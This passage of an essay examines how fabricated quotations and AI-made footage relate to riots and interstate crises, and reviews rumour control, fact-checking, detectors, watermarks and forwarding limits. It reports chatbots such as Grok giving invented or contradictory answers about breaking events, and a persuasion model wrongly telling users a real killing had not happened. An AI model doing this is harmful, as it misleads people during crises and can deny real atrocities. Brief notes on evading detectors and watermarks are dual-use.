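Even then, neither government seems to have come close to seeing a nuclear first strike as safer than waiting. McClafferty finds that both saw little to gain from using nuclear weapons first and thought they could control the escalation, although Indians and Pakistanis differed over how weak the incentives for first use were. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* reports less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between the two countries, and says that each side's choices sometimes surprised the other.

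India believes it showed in its last crisis with Pakistan that it can use conventional force without provoking a nuclear response, while Pakistan believes it showed that India can't do so without suffering unacceptable losses. If both act on those beliefs, the next crisis could begin with strikes on air bases, leaving much less time to find out whether a video is real.

### Crises over invented quotations

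Three earlier crises turned on something that a person had supposedly said, which no drone or satellite can check.

On 18 January 2003 a Cambodian newspaper, Rasmei Angkor, reported that the Thai actress Suvanant Kongying had said she would not come to Cambodia until it gave Thailand back Angkor Wat, the temple on Cambodia's flag. Suvanant denied saying it, and nobody has produced a recording. Nine days later Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, repeated the accusation in a speech and said she was worth less than the grass around the temple.

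On 29 January a crowd gathered outside Thailand's embassy in Phnom Penh. A radio station then broadcast another false rumour, that Thais had killed staff at the Cambodian embassy in Bangkok. The crowd burned the Thai embassy and attacked Thai-owned hotels and businesses, while the police did little for hours. Thailand's prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, threatened to send commandos. In the end Thailand sent military planes to evacuate more than 500 of its citizens, closed the border and downgraded relations. Cambodia apologised and agreed to pay compensation, and the two countries restored full relations within three months.

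Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a falsehood starting a crisis between states. Old resentment of Thailand and the official backing that Cambodia's prime minister gave the gossip also contributed, and some critics suspected that politicians looking ahead to an election that July did too. But Thailand was responding to a real attack on its embassy, so proving on 30 January that Suvanant had never mentioned Angkor Wat would not have undone the damage.

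In December 2016, a website called AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the post seven months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded with a nuclear warning on Twitter, saying Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was also a nuclear state. Israel's defence ministry replied that the quotation was fictitious.

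The falsehood did start this exchange, but neither country is known to have moved any forces. It helped that Israel and Pakistan share no border, had no troops facing each other and were not in a crisis at the time. The same careless post would have been far more dangerous if the story had been about India and the post had appeared in the second week of May 2025.

Early on 24 May 2017, Qatar's state news agency published remarks attributed to the country's ruler, Emir Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani. In them, he appeared to praise Iran as an Islamic power and to doubt that Trump would last long as president. Qatar soon said that hackers had planted the quotations, but Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting them. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and closed their borders and airspace to it. American intelligence officials later told the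 Washington Post that the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied.

The quotations look like a pretext for the blockade. Three of the four countries had withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar in 2014 over many of the same complaints. The demands they issued in June 2017, such as closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera and reducing ties with Iran, didn't depend on anything the emir was quoted as saying. Exposing the forgery didn't help Qatar much, since the blockade lasted until January 2021. The hack may have affected when the blockade began and supplied two weeks of angry coverage before the announcement.

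None of these forgeries needed AI. A cloned voice would have made Suvanant's denial less convincing and might have persuaded a more careful minister than Asif. It would have made little difference to the four governments that blockaded Qatar, because they did not need persuading.

### Wars that falsehoods accompanied

SIPRI (2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three the year before. No public evidence suggests that fabricated footage started any of them.

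Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, after months of planning. Fakes favouring each side followed. Khan, Khan and colleagues describe AI-made clips of Iranians celebrating the Israeli strikes, and a fabricated video of Iran's air defences shooting down an Israeli jet, which an account linked to Iran's government reposted. The jet video could not have fooled Israel's air force, which knew how many of its planes had returned. On 23 June, as Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, a video appeared to show the explosion at its gate. Several news organisations used it before analysts concluded that it was probably synthetic. Because the attack was real, the video misled people only about its details.

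A spoken claim was potentially more serious. An Iranian general, Mohsen Rezaei, said on state television that Pakistan had promised to attack Israel with nuclear weapons if Israel used them against Iran. Pakistan denied making the promise. An Israeli planner who believed Rezaei would have had to consider a second nuclear opponent, but there is no sign that anyone in Israel's government did. All these falsehoods spread during a war that had other causes.

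The same is true, as far as anyone can tell, of the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the largest new case of the year. Synthetic footage, including a fake sinking of the USS Abraham Lincoln, appeared after the first attack. Khan, Khan and colleagues also mention contradictory official statements, which make fakes harder to dismiss because there is no reliable account to compare them with. They also report misleading videos about the fighting between Pakistan and Afghanistan, many of them old footage of other conflicts, and say that these continued into 2026. They describe both conflicts briefly and identify no decision that a fake influenced.

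Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days in July 2025 and again in December. During the July fighting, people shared a picture of an aircraft dropping pink fire retardant on a wildfire in California as proof that Thailand was using chemical weapons. The claim could have worsened the conflict, because it accused Thailand of a war crime, but the fighting began before it spread. The governments' more serious dispute was over landmines that had injured Thai soldiers on patrol. Thailand said Cambodia had laid them recently, and Cambodia said they were left over from earlier wars, a disagreement that tests for synthetic video could not help resolve.

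The most damaging recording was genuine. In June, Hun Sen, by then president of Cambodia's senate, released a 17-minute phone call in which Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, called him "uncle" and spoke of a Thai army commander as an opponent. A coalition partner left her government, and on 1 July a court suspended her from office. When the fighting began three weeks later, the government in Bangkok was weakened and the army had little reason to listen to it. Paetongtarn had admitted that the call was real and apologised. A call forged with a voice generator might have caused the same uproar for a day, but she could have denied making it.

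## Early warning and local rumour control

Early warning means noticing signs of coming violence soon enough for somebody to act. Officials in the border town might know that riots have happened there before, that a court will rule on Friday on who owns the shrine's land, or that a rumour about the caretaker is spreading. They have years to prepare if the sign is a history of riots, but may have less than an hour to respond to a rumour.

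### What forecasters can see coming

The easiest part of early warning is identifying dangerous places, because riots tend to recur in the same towns. According to an essay by Ashutosh Varshney for the SSRC, an American research council, the worst sites of the 2002 killings in Gujarat were Ahmedabad, Vadodara and Godhra, which were already the state's most violence-prone towns in records for 1950 to 1995. Knowing this didn't protect the victims, because in many places the police did little to stop the attackers.

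Festivals, elections and court verdicts are also predictable. Before India's Supreme Court ruled in November 2019 on the site of the demolished mosque in Ayodhya, the authorities sent thousands of officers to the city, and Hindu and Muslim leaders appealed for calm. No major riot followed, but there might not have been one even without these precautions.

By the summer of 1967, Detroit was looking for warning signs in 12 indicators, such as crime, truancy and welfare, and in rumours that residents and field workers reported, according to Pimentel's *Det(riot)ers* (2020), a history thesis based on the city's archives. That July the city had one of the worst American riots of the century, in which 43 people died. It began after police raided an unlicensed bar. Police had carried out 76 such raids in 1966, so treating each raid as a warning would have produced a false alarm more than once a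 week.

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. In Africa and the Middle East, it forecasts deaths for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. It uses data including past deaths, population, political institutions, economic development and drought. It mainly forecasts fighting that involves a government's forces, so it would miss most communal riots.

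For the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares along the Kenya-Somalia border. Only seven squares reached that level, so at least 12 of the 19 warnings were false. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which reports these figures, notes that the forecast closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. The paper compares VIEWS with a rival model that flagged eight squares, and may have used an example that made VIEWS look bad. Still, any forecast that relies heavily on past deaths will be weakest where violence is new.

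A project in Liberia came closer to forecasting riots. Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014), in *Predicting Local Violence*, used conditions in 242 communities in 2008 to identify what had preceded violence in 2010. They then made forecasts for 2012 before collecting that year's data. Their best model correctly predicted 88% of the violence, but it predicted violence about four times as often as it occurred, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Predicting Local Violence in Liberia*. Only about one warning in five was therefore right. Five of the 56 possible risk factors were reliable, including the size of the town and whether minorities had a place in its leadership.

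The model's overall accuracy was between 33% and 50%, but that figure makes it look worse than it is. A forecast of peace everywhere would have been right at least three-quarters of the time without warning anyone.

### Why rare riots produce false alarms

Even a very good model will raise many false alarms about something rare. Suppose there are 1,000 tense towns and ten of them will riot in the coming year. A model flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990. It has issued 108 warnings, and 99 of them are false.

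Predicting the month of a riot is even harder, because on average fewer than one town riots in any month, but the same error rate still produces about 100 false alarms. News of a rumour helps more. Suppose local staff pick up a violent rumour in eight of the nine towns the model correctly flagged for the year, and in 20 of the 99 it flagged wrongly.

| Basis for the warning | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share correct |
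|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the year | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Forecast for one month | 0.75 on average | About 100 | Under 1% |
| Forecast for the year, plus a violent rumour | 8 | 20 | 29% |

Whether 8% is good enough depends on the response. It justifies collecting the phone numbers of clerics and caretakers but not imposing a curfew, and residents who have lived through several needless curfews may ignore the next one. A forecast that gives a probability is more useful than a yes or no, because officials can take minor precautions when the risk is small and send troops only when it is large. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a contest that asked for forecasts of this kind, with the uncertainty included.

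Some apparent false alarms may be successes. If police act on a warning and nobody riots, the records will look the same as if there had never been any danger.

### Peaceful cities and riot-prone ones

Eight cities accounted for 46% of deaths in India's Hindu-Muslim riots between 1950 and 1995, though only about 6% of Indians lived in them. USIP reports that Varshney compared three of these cities, each with a more peaceful city that had roughly the same proportions of Hindus and Muslims.

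| Riot-prone city | Peaceful city | Deadly riots in the peaceful city |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmedabad | Surat | One between 1950 and 1995 |
| Aligarh | Calicut | None |
| Hyderabad | Lucknow | Two, in 1924 and 1941 |

The peaceful cities had strong associations with both Hindu and Muslim members, such as trade unions, business groups, professional bodies and political parties. These groups stood to lose from a split, so their members worked to stop rumours and put pressure on people who wanted violence. Friendships between neighbours also helped, but less. Varshney found that politicians and criminal gangs could break up these friendships more easily than they could break up organisations.

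In the border town, a trader from the majority who sits on the market committee would probably have a minority trader's number and could ring to ask what was burning. The committee could then tell all its members at once that the shrine was safe, so each would know that the others had heard.

Peace may produce such associations rather than result from them, since people are unlikely to join a film club with neighbours who burned their shops. Varshney's main answer is the history of Ahmedabad, which had many mixed organisations in 1947 and escaped the riots that accompanied the partition of India. Those organisations had declined by 1969, for reasons Varshney says were unrelated to religious tension. That year a rumour spread that a Muslim had killed a cow, and 633 people died in five days.

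Horowitz suggested another explanation, that it may be harder to unite one whole religion against another where people have several rivalries, regardless of which clubs exist. Lucknow's Muslims are divided between Sunnis and Shias, while Calicut has caste divisions among Hindus and a large Christian community.

Varshney replied with the example of Bhiwandi, a town near Bombay that had been among India's most riot-prone. Over about three years, residents built mixed neighbourhood organisations that worked on practical problems such as sanitation and electricity. The town had no riots after 1985, even in 1990–93, when riots across India were at their worst since 1947. This is good evidence that people can build such ties after violence. But many of these groups were peace committees promoted by a local police chief, who was probably also willing to arrest rioters. It is therefore unclear how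 much of the calm was due to the committees and how much to good policing.

Three pairs of cities are also too few to rule out every other difference between them as an explanation. Building mixed associations takes time, too. Varshney thinks that attempts to do so just after a civil war are likely to fail in the short run, and a town can't build one overnight in response to a clip.

### Rumour-control centres in American cities

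The Kerner Commission, which President Lyndon Johnson appointed to investigate the American riots of 1967, found that rumours made tension and disorder significantly worse in more than 65% of the disturbances it studied. Rumours turned incidents into riots in Tampa and New Haven, and made existing unrest harder to control in Detroit and Newark. The 65% figure is a judgement about what made the disturbances worse, so it can't show how many riots would have been avoided without rumours.

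The commission recommended offices that would collect, check and counter rumours, preferably outside police departments. Chicago already had one, called Rumor Central, and at least 97 cities eventually set up something similar, CityLab reports. Walter Webb of the International City Managers' Association described the basic idea as a well-publicised phone number that people could call in tense times to report incidents or check what they had heard.

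Detroit's centre opened in March 1968. Staff logged each call, consulted maps, files and other agencies, and then rang the caller back. If a caller reported an event under way, they asked for details. If the rumour was a prediction, such as a riot on 1 July, they read out a statement that riots were not inevitable and that repeating such stories did no good. Pimentel found that the July story had reached one caller through five people: a cleaner, the neighbour of a woman in the suburbs, the woman herself, the aunt of the caller's neighbour, and that neighbour.

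The centres were busiest after the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968. Detroit's took 1,399 calls on 7 April alone. Chicago's handled 40,000 in five days with 47 staff and 35 volunteers, according to Time's *Rampage & Restraint*. Callers had heard that a mob had lynched two nuns, or that the activist Stokely Carmichael had landed from a submarine in Lake Michigan. Chicago's workers averaged nearly a hundred calls each per day, so they can't have investigated every one, but a single check could answer everyone who had heard the same story.

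Time magazine suggested that Chicago's toll of 11 deaths might have been far higher without the centre. That is a guess, and testing it would require comparing Chicago with similar cities that had no centre.

Calls to Detroit's centre fell from about 118 a day in mid-March 1968 to 17 a day between May and July, and to about one a day for the rest of the year. Pimentel gives several reasons. The city's main newspapers, on strike when the centre opened, resumed printing in August, so people had another way to check the news. The centre also took staff away from other work. But most of the fall came before the newspapers returned, so the end of the strike can explain only part of it. The novelty had also worn off, and Detroit had no new riot to prompt calls.

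A more serious weakness was that the centre's callers came mainly from white suburbs. A common rumour was that black militants planned to kill white children. The police answered the phones at night and at weekends, which probably put off black residents who had reason to distrust them. The centre may have calmed frightened suburban residents, but it had little contact with the neighbourhoods where the 1967 riot had taken place.

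KUOW's *Seattle officials feared these rumors would start race riots* (2018) criticises the city's rumour centre more broadly, arguing that officials went after rumours instead of the racism behind the unrest. Correcting false reports of police beatings by phone could do nothing about the beatings that did happen.

### Una Hakika

A Kenyan service called Una Hakika, Swahili for "Are you sure?", tried to avoid some of these problems by working through local people. The Sentinel Project, a Canadian organisation, launched it in October 2013 in the Tana Delta, where massacres between Orma herders and Pokomo farmers had killed about 170 people in 2012–13. News spread poorly in the area, which had no local radio station, and some residents knew little about villages within sight of theirs.

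*Una Hakika* (Boyd, Green and colleagues, 2015), the project's own report, describes how it handled rumours. Anyone could report one by free text message, by phone, online or in person. Staff dealt first with the rumours most likely to lead to violence, and checked them with the police, other organisations and people nearby, using more than one source where they could. They usually replied through the channel the person had used. About 200 trained volunteers carried messages to people who couldn't read, and staff asked community or religious leaders to help with the most inflammatory rumours.

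Staff replied only to places that had reported the rumour, because a village that had not heard about a supposed attack might first learn of it from the denial. When a report of violence was true, staff sometimes delayed the reply briefly while tempers cooled and they consulted local leaders. They also added context, for example that a supposed battle had been a fight between two people.

In two years the service gained 1,591 subscribers, about one in 15 of the delta's adult mobile phone users, and investigated 369 rumours. Surveys in 12 villages in January 2014 and September 2015 suggest that residents were better informed by the end. News from neighbouring villages and the rest of the county reached them three to four days sooner. About 10% named Una Hakika as their most trusted source, behind only radio and television. One volunteer told DW that people no longer panicked as they once had.

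These results are encouraging but weak evidence that the service prevented violence. Boyd and colleagues warn that their surveys don't establish cause. Many respondents volunteered at village meetings, and the surveys had no comparison group of villages without the service. The massacres had also stopped before the service began, after the government sent in a large security force. In August 2015, land disputes in one part of the delta led to reprisals and several deaths, even though the project's staff had identified that area as high-risk nine months earlier.

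The Sentinel Project later took the model to other places, including Yambio in South Sudan, where people could also send reports by WhatsApp. Humanitarian Grand Challenge's *The Sentinel Project Case Study 1* (2025) says evaluators judged the 2020–22 phase successful, with more than 27,000 subscribers and key software updates completed. These results don't measure violence, and the same funder's *Learnings from the Sentinel Project* calls for more capacity to evaluate the impact of such work rigorously.

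### Police and religious leaders

A rumour service can tell people that a shrine reported destroyed is still standing, but it can't stop those who want to riot anyway. Police can stop them by making rioting riskier, since Horowitz says rioters weigh the risk. The Kerner Commission concluded that the police's response to the first incident often decided whether it stayed small.

Detroit provides a rough comparison. In August 1966 a crowd threw rocks and bottles at police there. Officers closed bars and liquor stores and avoided mass arrests, and the trouble ended within three days. In July 1967 police withdrew from the area around a bar they had raided, hoping to calm the crowd, and looting spread within hours. The two crowds may have differed in other ways. Too much force can also make things worse. Experienced police administrators told the commission that sirens draw people into the street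 and that riot guns can anger a crowd that might have gone home.

Getting enough officers to the scene takes time. In one American city of more than a million people, only 44 officers were in the riot area when a major disorder began. Calling in, equipping and briefing off-duty officers took an hour and a half to two hours. Commanders who are warned of a date can do this beforehand.

Sending extra police can create a new grievance. In March 2015, residents of Ngao, a Pokomo village in the Tana Delta, reported that strangers were planting bombs to disrupt Easter. The authorities set up a police camp nearby, and a rival Orma village then complained that the government was siding with Ngao. Boyd and colleagues think people sometimes spread false reports to get police protection or to turn the police against their neighbours. A fabricated clip would make this kind of deception easier.

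Religious leaders can reach people who distrust the police, but their influence is also limited. The qazi in Ujjain asked people to stay indoors, but some came out anyway, perhaps because they thought their leaders had given in. In the border town, the most useful speaker is probably a cleric from the majority, since its members are gathering in the street. An appeal in person, or over the loudspeaker of a building people know, would be better than a recorded message, which listeners might think is fake.

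### A convincing video in under an hour

None of these evaluations tested a rumour service against synthetic footage, so we can only judge how well one might cope from how it works. The most obvious problem is speed. In August 2015 a rumour about a missing fisherman took five days to cross the Tana Delta, partly because it followed the roads and river crossings. By the fifth day someone had found the body, and officials were using Una Hakika to send out accurate information. The clip of the burning shrine, by contrast, could reach most of the town before one in the morning.

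Checking a clip can be quick. Professional fact-checkers have to work from the footage, but a volunteer who lives beside the shrine it shows can look out of the window. The delays come before and after the check. Someone has to report the clip, which may be in private groups that no staff member belongs to, and someone has to be awake to deal with it. The result then has to reach the people who saw the clip.

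Una Hakika's practice of replying only where people had reported a rumour suits stories that move from village to village. It would help less with a clip that spreads everywhere within an hour, because most people would already have heard about it, and a public announcement would be better. In 1967, local news organisations in some American cities had agreed to hold back reports of a new disturbance for 30 minutes to an hour, but nobody can make that agreement with thousands of people in chat groups.

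The video also makes the answer harder to believe. In the delta, a text message from a trusted service competed with something a neighbour had said, but in the border town it would compete with pictures of flames. A call from someone the resident knows may work better, since the resident can ask questions and the caller can answer from outside the gate. This depends on the volunteer having earned people's trust before that night, and having volunteers from both communities would help.

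Forecasts are most useful for this kind of preparation. Officials can still use a model that is wrong about 11 towns in 12 to choose where to recruit volunteers, and they can use the calendar to decide which nights to staff the phones. Even a well-prepared town can protect only itself, because people elsewhere have never met its volunteers.

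## Verifying footage and slowing its spread

People in the next town, or in the capital across the border, can't see the shrine for themselves. They need someone else to finish checking the clip before it reaches everyone.

### Checking the clip of the shrine

Suppose a fact-checker in a distant city receives the clip at half past midnight. Her best option is to phone someone near the shrine. She could have an answer in five minutes if she has a number, but without one she may not reach anyone before morning. She should ask for a live video call and request something nobody could have prepared for, such as holding up a sheet of paper with a word she has just chosen. A recording of an undamaged shrine might be old or synthetic, but live video that responds to her request would be much harder to fake.

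While the phone rings, she can check for an earlier copy of the clip by taking a few stills and running a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online. A copy from last year would prove that the clip doesn't show a new event. She learns very little if the search finds nothing, because the clip may be new and genuine, newly generated, or an old one that someone has mirrored or cropped to defeat the search.

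She can also compare the shrine's roofline, its gate and the hills behind it with street-level photographs and satellite maps. A mismatch suggests the footage comes from somewhere else, but a match proves less because a video generator can imitate the real shrine.

Weather records can expose a clip that shows dry ground on a night of heavy rain. Shadows help to date footage shot in sunlight, because of a simple relationship:

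tan(angle of the sun above the horizon) = height of an object ÷ length of its shadow

Shadows can help establish what time footage was filmed, but only if it was filmed in sunlight. If a three-metre gatepost casts a three-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. On a given date in a given place, the sun is at that height at most twice, and the direction of the shadow shows whether it was morning or afternoon.

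Satellites are slower still. NASA publishes heat detections from around the world, usually within three hours of a satellite passing overhead, but the sensor most useful for small fires has pixels about 375 metres wide, so it can miss a burning building. Ordinary satellite photographs need daylight and a clear sky. After India bombed a camp at Balakot in Pakistan in February 2019 and said it had killed about 300 militants, Reuters used satellite images to show that the buildings were still standing, but the decisive image was taken six days after the strike.

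The times below are rough estimates for an experienced checker.

| Check | Time | What it can show | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live call to someone at the shrine | 5 to 15 minutes with a number, otherwise hours | Whether the shrine is burning now | Nobody answers, or viewers distrust whoever does |
| Search for an earlier copy | 2 to 15 minutes | That the footage is old | The footage is new, altered or generated |
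| Matching the location | 20 minutes to several hours | That the footage shows another place | A generator has copied the real building |
| Weather and shadows | 15 minutes to an hour | That the date or time is wrong | The clip shows a close-up or a dark street |
| Satellite heat sensors | 3 to 12 hours | That something large burned | The fire is small or the sky is cloudy |
| Satellite photographs | A day to a week | Whether the roof is damaged | The sky is cloudy or the damage is indoors |

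These times matter because a clip keeps spreading while someone checks it. Suppose 20 people have the clip at midnight, when the check starts, and the number doubles every ten minutes. If the check takes 20 minutes, 80 people have the clip when it ends. If it takes 90 minutes, 10,240 do, and the correction has not yet reached any of them. Real clips spread less smoothly, since one post can reach several hundred people at once and growth slows when most of the town has seen the clip.

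### What fact-checkers managed in May 2025

Professional fact-checkers responded the same day when India struck Pakistan early on 7 May 2025, but false posts spread faster. By the time DW published *Fact check* (2025), one video of missiles in the night sky, which posts presented as the Indian attack, had 5 million views. A reverse image search led DW to the original footage of Iranian missiles hitting Israel, which an Indian state channel had published on 1 October 2024. The apparent inset map of the target was the channel's logo. In another clip, the supposed Pakistani victims were speaking Arabic, and somebody had posted it three weeks earlier with the hashtag "Gaza".

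Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, had examined about 70 separate false posts by the end of that day, according to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025). The fact-checking site BOOM published what it knew as it went instead of waiting for a complete story. To check videos in which Indian leaders seemed to apologise to Pakistan, BOOM extracted the audio and ran it through several detection programs on Deepfake-o-meter, an open-source service from the University at Buffalo. Pratik Sinha of Alt News said the group's fact-checks also reached WhatsApp and that YouTubers quoted them.

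Nobody measured how many viewers of a false post saw the correction. Television was a particular problem because channels rarely retracted or apologised for their false reports, and some ignored the Indian government's own denials.

Straight after the strikes, Indian officials held press conferences with images of the damage. Jency Jacob, who runs BOOM, thought this satisfied Indian audiences for a time, so they felt less need to invent footage. The worst Indian falsehoods came the next day, when channels may have wanted more news than the government was giving them. This is one editor's impression, but it suggests that officials who have real pictures should publish them before anyone asks.

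### Automated detectors

A detector is a program that estimates whether the patterns in a file look more like a camera's or a generator's. It may check for odd edges where a generated patch meets the original picture, lighting that drifts between frames, or irregularities in the fine detail. Developers train it on examples of both, so it learns the traces that particular generators leave.

A new generator leaves different traces from older ones, which *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* identifies as the field's central unsolved problem. Messaging apps make it worse by compressing videos, which discards the fine detail that contains many of the traces. A forger can deliberately remove more detail by smoothing the clip and saving it again.

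The benchmark Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested this with fakes that circulated online in 2024. Open-source video detectors scored about 50% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both generators and detectors have changed since then, but in 2026 detectors still struggled with the crisis footage that had fooled all of Liang's reviewers. Detectors built to examine faces are also poorly suited to fakes of a burning building.

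Even a fairly accurate detector would be dangerous if it deleted footage automatically. Suppose people upload 1,000 clips of unrest in one night, and 20 are synthetic. A detector that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real clips will flag 16 fakes and 98 genuine recordings. If the platform deletes everything flagged, about six out of seven deletions will remove real evidence, perhaps including footage of a massacre. A detector is more useful for choosing which clips a person should look at first.

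### Signed files and watermarks

Provenance data lets an honest photographer show where a file came from. The most developed open standard is Content Credentials, developed by C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. When a camera or editing program saves a picture, it calculates a short code from the contents, adds a record of what it did, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and if someone later changes the picture, the code no longer matches. A signature can't prove that a scene is genuine, because a forger could use a signing camera to film fake footage on a screen.

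A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator spreads through the picture or sound. It tends to survive compression better than a separate record does, but detecting it usually requires software from the company that made the generator. Since December 2025, Google has let people upload a video to its Gemini app and ask whether it carries Google's watermark. If the app finds none, the video could still have come from another company's generator.

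A mark is good evidence that AI made or edited a file, although someone could add one to a genuine atrocity video by running it through an AI editor. A missing mark proves almost nothing. Most phones don't sign their videos, many apps remove the record, and a screen recording doesn't copy it. Someone who runs an open-weight generator at home can often turn off the watermark. Suppose that 80% of synthetic clips and 98% of real ones reach viewers without a readable mark. If a viewer initially thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or fake, finding no mark should lower the probability that it is fake only from 50% to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.98), or about 45%.

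This could change if cameras, generators and messaging apps all kept the same kind of record. WITNESS, which has campaigned for an open standard, says "provenance that doesn't travel across platforms isn't provenance".

### Asking a chatbot

During the fighting in May 2025, users of X asked Grok, the site's chatbot, whether Indian forces had really entered Pakistan or destroyed Karachi's port. Rizvi told the Reuters Institute that Grok's answers were often invented or out of date and made false reports more credible. A month later, during the war between Israel and Iran, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that Grok gave contradictory answers about the same AI-made video of a wrecked airport, sometimes within minutes.

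The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a more systematic test that year. It asked seven chatbots to identify the location, date and photographer of ten news photographs. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right.

These results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which are far more capable and can search the web as they work. A current model could probably trace the Israeli missile footage in seconds. Breaking news is harder, because a chatbot asked about an event ten minutes old has little to search. If the first reports are false, as they were about Karachi's port, it may find nothing else. It could still tell the user that nobody has confirmed the fire and suggest whom to call.

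### Talking people out of a false story

Chatbots have done better with people who already believe a conspiracy theory. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). About half talked to a Google model instructed to change their minds. A quarter read a list of 15 sourced facts, and the rest debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

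The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. On a 0-to-100 scale, people's belief in their own theory fell about 7 points more than in the cats-and-dogs group and about 6 points more than in the group that read the list. Average conspiracy belief started in the sixties, so the typical participant still leaned towards a conspiracy afterwards.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, prompted people to say what evidence would change their minds, and pointed them to reliable sources. This is encouraging for flashpoints, because facts are scarce at first.

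But the experiments took place 3 to 11 days after the shootings, when a riot would usually be over. In the Kirk study, the conversations didn't change support for political violence, which was already very low. Participants had also agreed to take a survey, unlike people on their way to join a crowd. And a private conversation doesn't tell people what their neighbours believe. In the game that Basu and colleagues describe, that uncertainty can be enough to make them fight.

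It was unclear whether the effects lasted. After another attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the model about the first attempt were less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

More worryingly, the model wrongly told people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered, about a week after his widely reported killing. If a chatbot made the same error about a real massacre, it would be telling people that the massacre hadn't happened. Costello and colleagues also acknowledge that people could use this method to strengthen false beliefs.

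### Slower forwarding

Limits on forwarding apply to true and false messages alike, so nobody has to judge whether a clip is real. After the lynchings of 2018, WhatsApp restricted users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, and it extended the limit worldwide in January 2019. Since April 2020, a message that has passed through a chain of five or more forwards can be sent on to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp said the spread of such messages fell by 70% after this change.

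Suppose a limit stretched the doubling time in the earlier calculation from 10 minutes to 20. After an hour and a half, about 450 people would have the clip instead of 10,240. That delay could give the fact-checker time to reach the caretaker.

The limit is less effective against a clip that people are determined to share. A single WhatsApp group can hold 1,024 people, so one forward may reach a neighbourhood, and anyone can save the clip and post it again as a new message. Philipe Melo and colleagues (2019) simulated the limits with data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and found that they could significantly delay the spread of content but could not stop highly viral material. WhatsApp's 70% figure also refers to messages, not attacks, and the limit of five chats was already in force during the 2019 killings in Bihar.

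Slowing the spread of footage also slows real warnings. If the shrine really were burning, or a mob were on its way, residents would want the warning to reach twice as many people every ten minutes.

Asking people to think about accuracy is a gentler way to slow their sharing. Rojas-Constain (2024), in *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes*, asked half of 525 Colombian participants to judge whether a neutral headline was true before they saw other items. This group was then less willing than the rest to share a false headline about the disease mpox. The question made no significant difference to a fake video of a dog carrying a baby, perhaps because people don't care whether such a video is real. Footage of a burning shrine differs from both the headline and the dog video, and the study measured only what people said they would share. Participants were also about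 twice as willing to share most items privately as publicly, so monitoring only public posts could miss much of the spread.

### Notes and crisis protocols

Crowd-written notes can slow a post's spread once they appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts on X that received a Community Note with similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46%. Over a post's whole life, they fell by only about 12%, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. This protects against one side voting down the other, but agreement takes time and may be hardest to reach when two communities are close to violence. Notes also don't appear on copies of a clip shared in private chats.

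Crisis protocols are plans that platforms agree on before a crisis. The best known followed the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, which the killer streamed live on Facebook. A user first reported the video 29 minutes after the stream began. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the next 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload, but nearly 300,000 got onto the site before they were removed. Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, now share digital fingerprints of such footage so that each company can block copies.

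That system suits a single real video that everyone agrees to suppress. Someone would first have to establish that the burning shrine clip was false, and a forger with a generator could post ten different versions, each with a new fingerprint. The EU's Digital Services Act has a crisis mechanism, but the European Commission can use it only after a recommendation from a board of national regulators. It could help in a war that lasts for months, but it is unlikely to take effect in time for a riot that starts overnight.

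Fast removal can also destroy evidence. In 2020 Human Rights Watch rechecked 5,396 online items cited in its reports, many of them showing abuses, and found that at least 619 were gone. Some uploaders may have deleted their own posts, but platforms had also been removing violent material that investigators needed, from Syria and elsewhere.

### Shutting down the internet

The bluntest measure is to cut off the internet in a whole district or state. Indian authorities do this often; the campaign group Access Now counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2024. In principle a shutdown could stop the clip at midnight, but it would also stop the caretaker's video, the fact-check, the cleric's appeal and, unless voice calls still work, the phone call.

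In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Jan Rydzak used daily records of protests and internet shutdowns across India in 2016 to test how shutdowns affect protest. Violence tended to increase during shutdowns, and each successive day of protest was typically more violent than it would have been with the internet on. The effect on peaceful protests was unclear. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march needs organisers who can reach people and keep order, while a small group can throw stones without them.

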